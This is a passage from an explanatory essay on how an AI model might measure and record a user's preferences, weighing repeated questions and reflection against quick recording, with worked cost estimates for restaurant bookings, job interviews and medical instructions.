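More answers would help, but an assistant would need about 25 before the conversation and 25 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point change in one person, and by then the questions might have changed her view. Asking more questions on each occasion is easier. In a separate test with 100 people, Rahman and colleagues found that the short questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.76, where 1 means no measurement noise, and that three together reached 0.85 to 0.94. But a longer questionnaire doesn't average out someone's mood that day.

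An assistant can record what someone said, when she said it and what came just before. If it asks several times, it can estimate how much her answers vary, and it can show her those answers together to find out which she prefers. It usually can't determine whether its conversation caused a small change in her answer. A randomized trial can show how the prompts affect people on average and whether they make later answers steadier.

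Widening the uncertainty range around her answer after reflection and asking her again is more honest than subtracting the trial's average shift of 0.4 points. Subtracting it would remove the average shift across all users, but some of them may have moved by more than a point and others not at all. It would also replace her answer with one she never gave.

### When a quick record is better

The waiting and repeated questions take time, and people may stop answering carefully, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seem to have done. Asking people the same question again can also suggest that their first answer was wrong.

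Unreflective answers aren't a neutral standard either, because they can depend on someone's mood, the order of the options or a factual mistake. If the assistant can ask only once, a short, balanced period of reflection may be better than none, as it was in the earlier model despite the temporary push.

These are good reasons not to use the full procedure for everything. Suppose 30% of an assistant's records are wrong, and asking again takes a minute and catches half of the errors. If an error takes two minutes to fix, as with a restaurant booking, asking again saves 0.3 minutes on average (0.3 × 0.5 × 2), less than the minute it takes. If an error leads an agent to turn down a job interview that would take ten hours of applications to replace, asking again saves 90 minutes on average.

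Recording a preference quickly is better when mistakes do little harm, are easy to reverse and are soon noticed. If the assistant books a quiet restaurant and the woman finds it dull, she can say so the next morning. She has learned something from the dinner that an interview might not have revealed, and the assistant can update its record immediately. It should also act at once on a remark that she is vegetarian, because its suggestions would be useless while it waited a month to confirm this.

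Agents already treat some actions as more serious than others. Meta says Muse checks with people before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A system could make the same distinction in its records. A user's preference for short emails can change every time she corrects a draft, but an instruction about her medical care should stay marked as provisional until she has confirmed it on another day. If she has to decide before then, the assistant should use the best answer it has and tell whoever acts on it how recently she gave it and what she had just been told.
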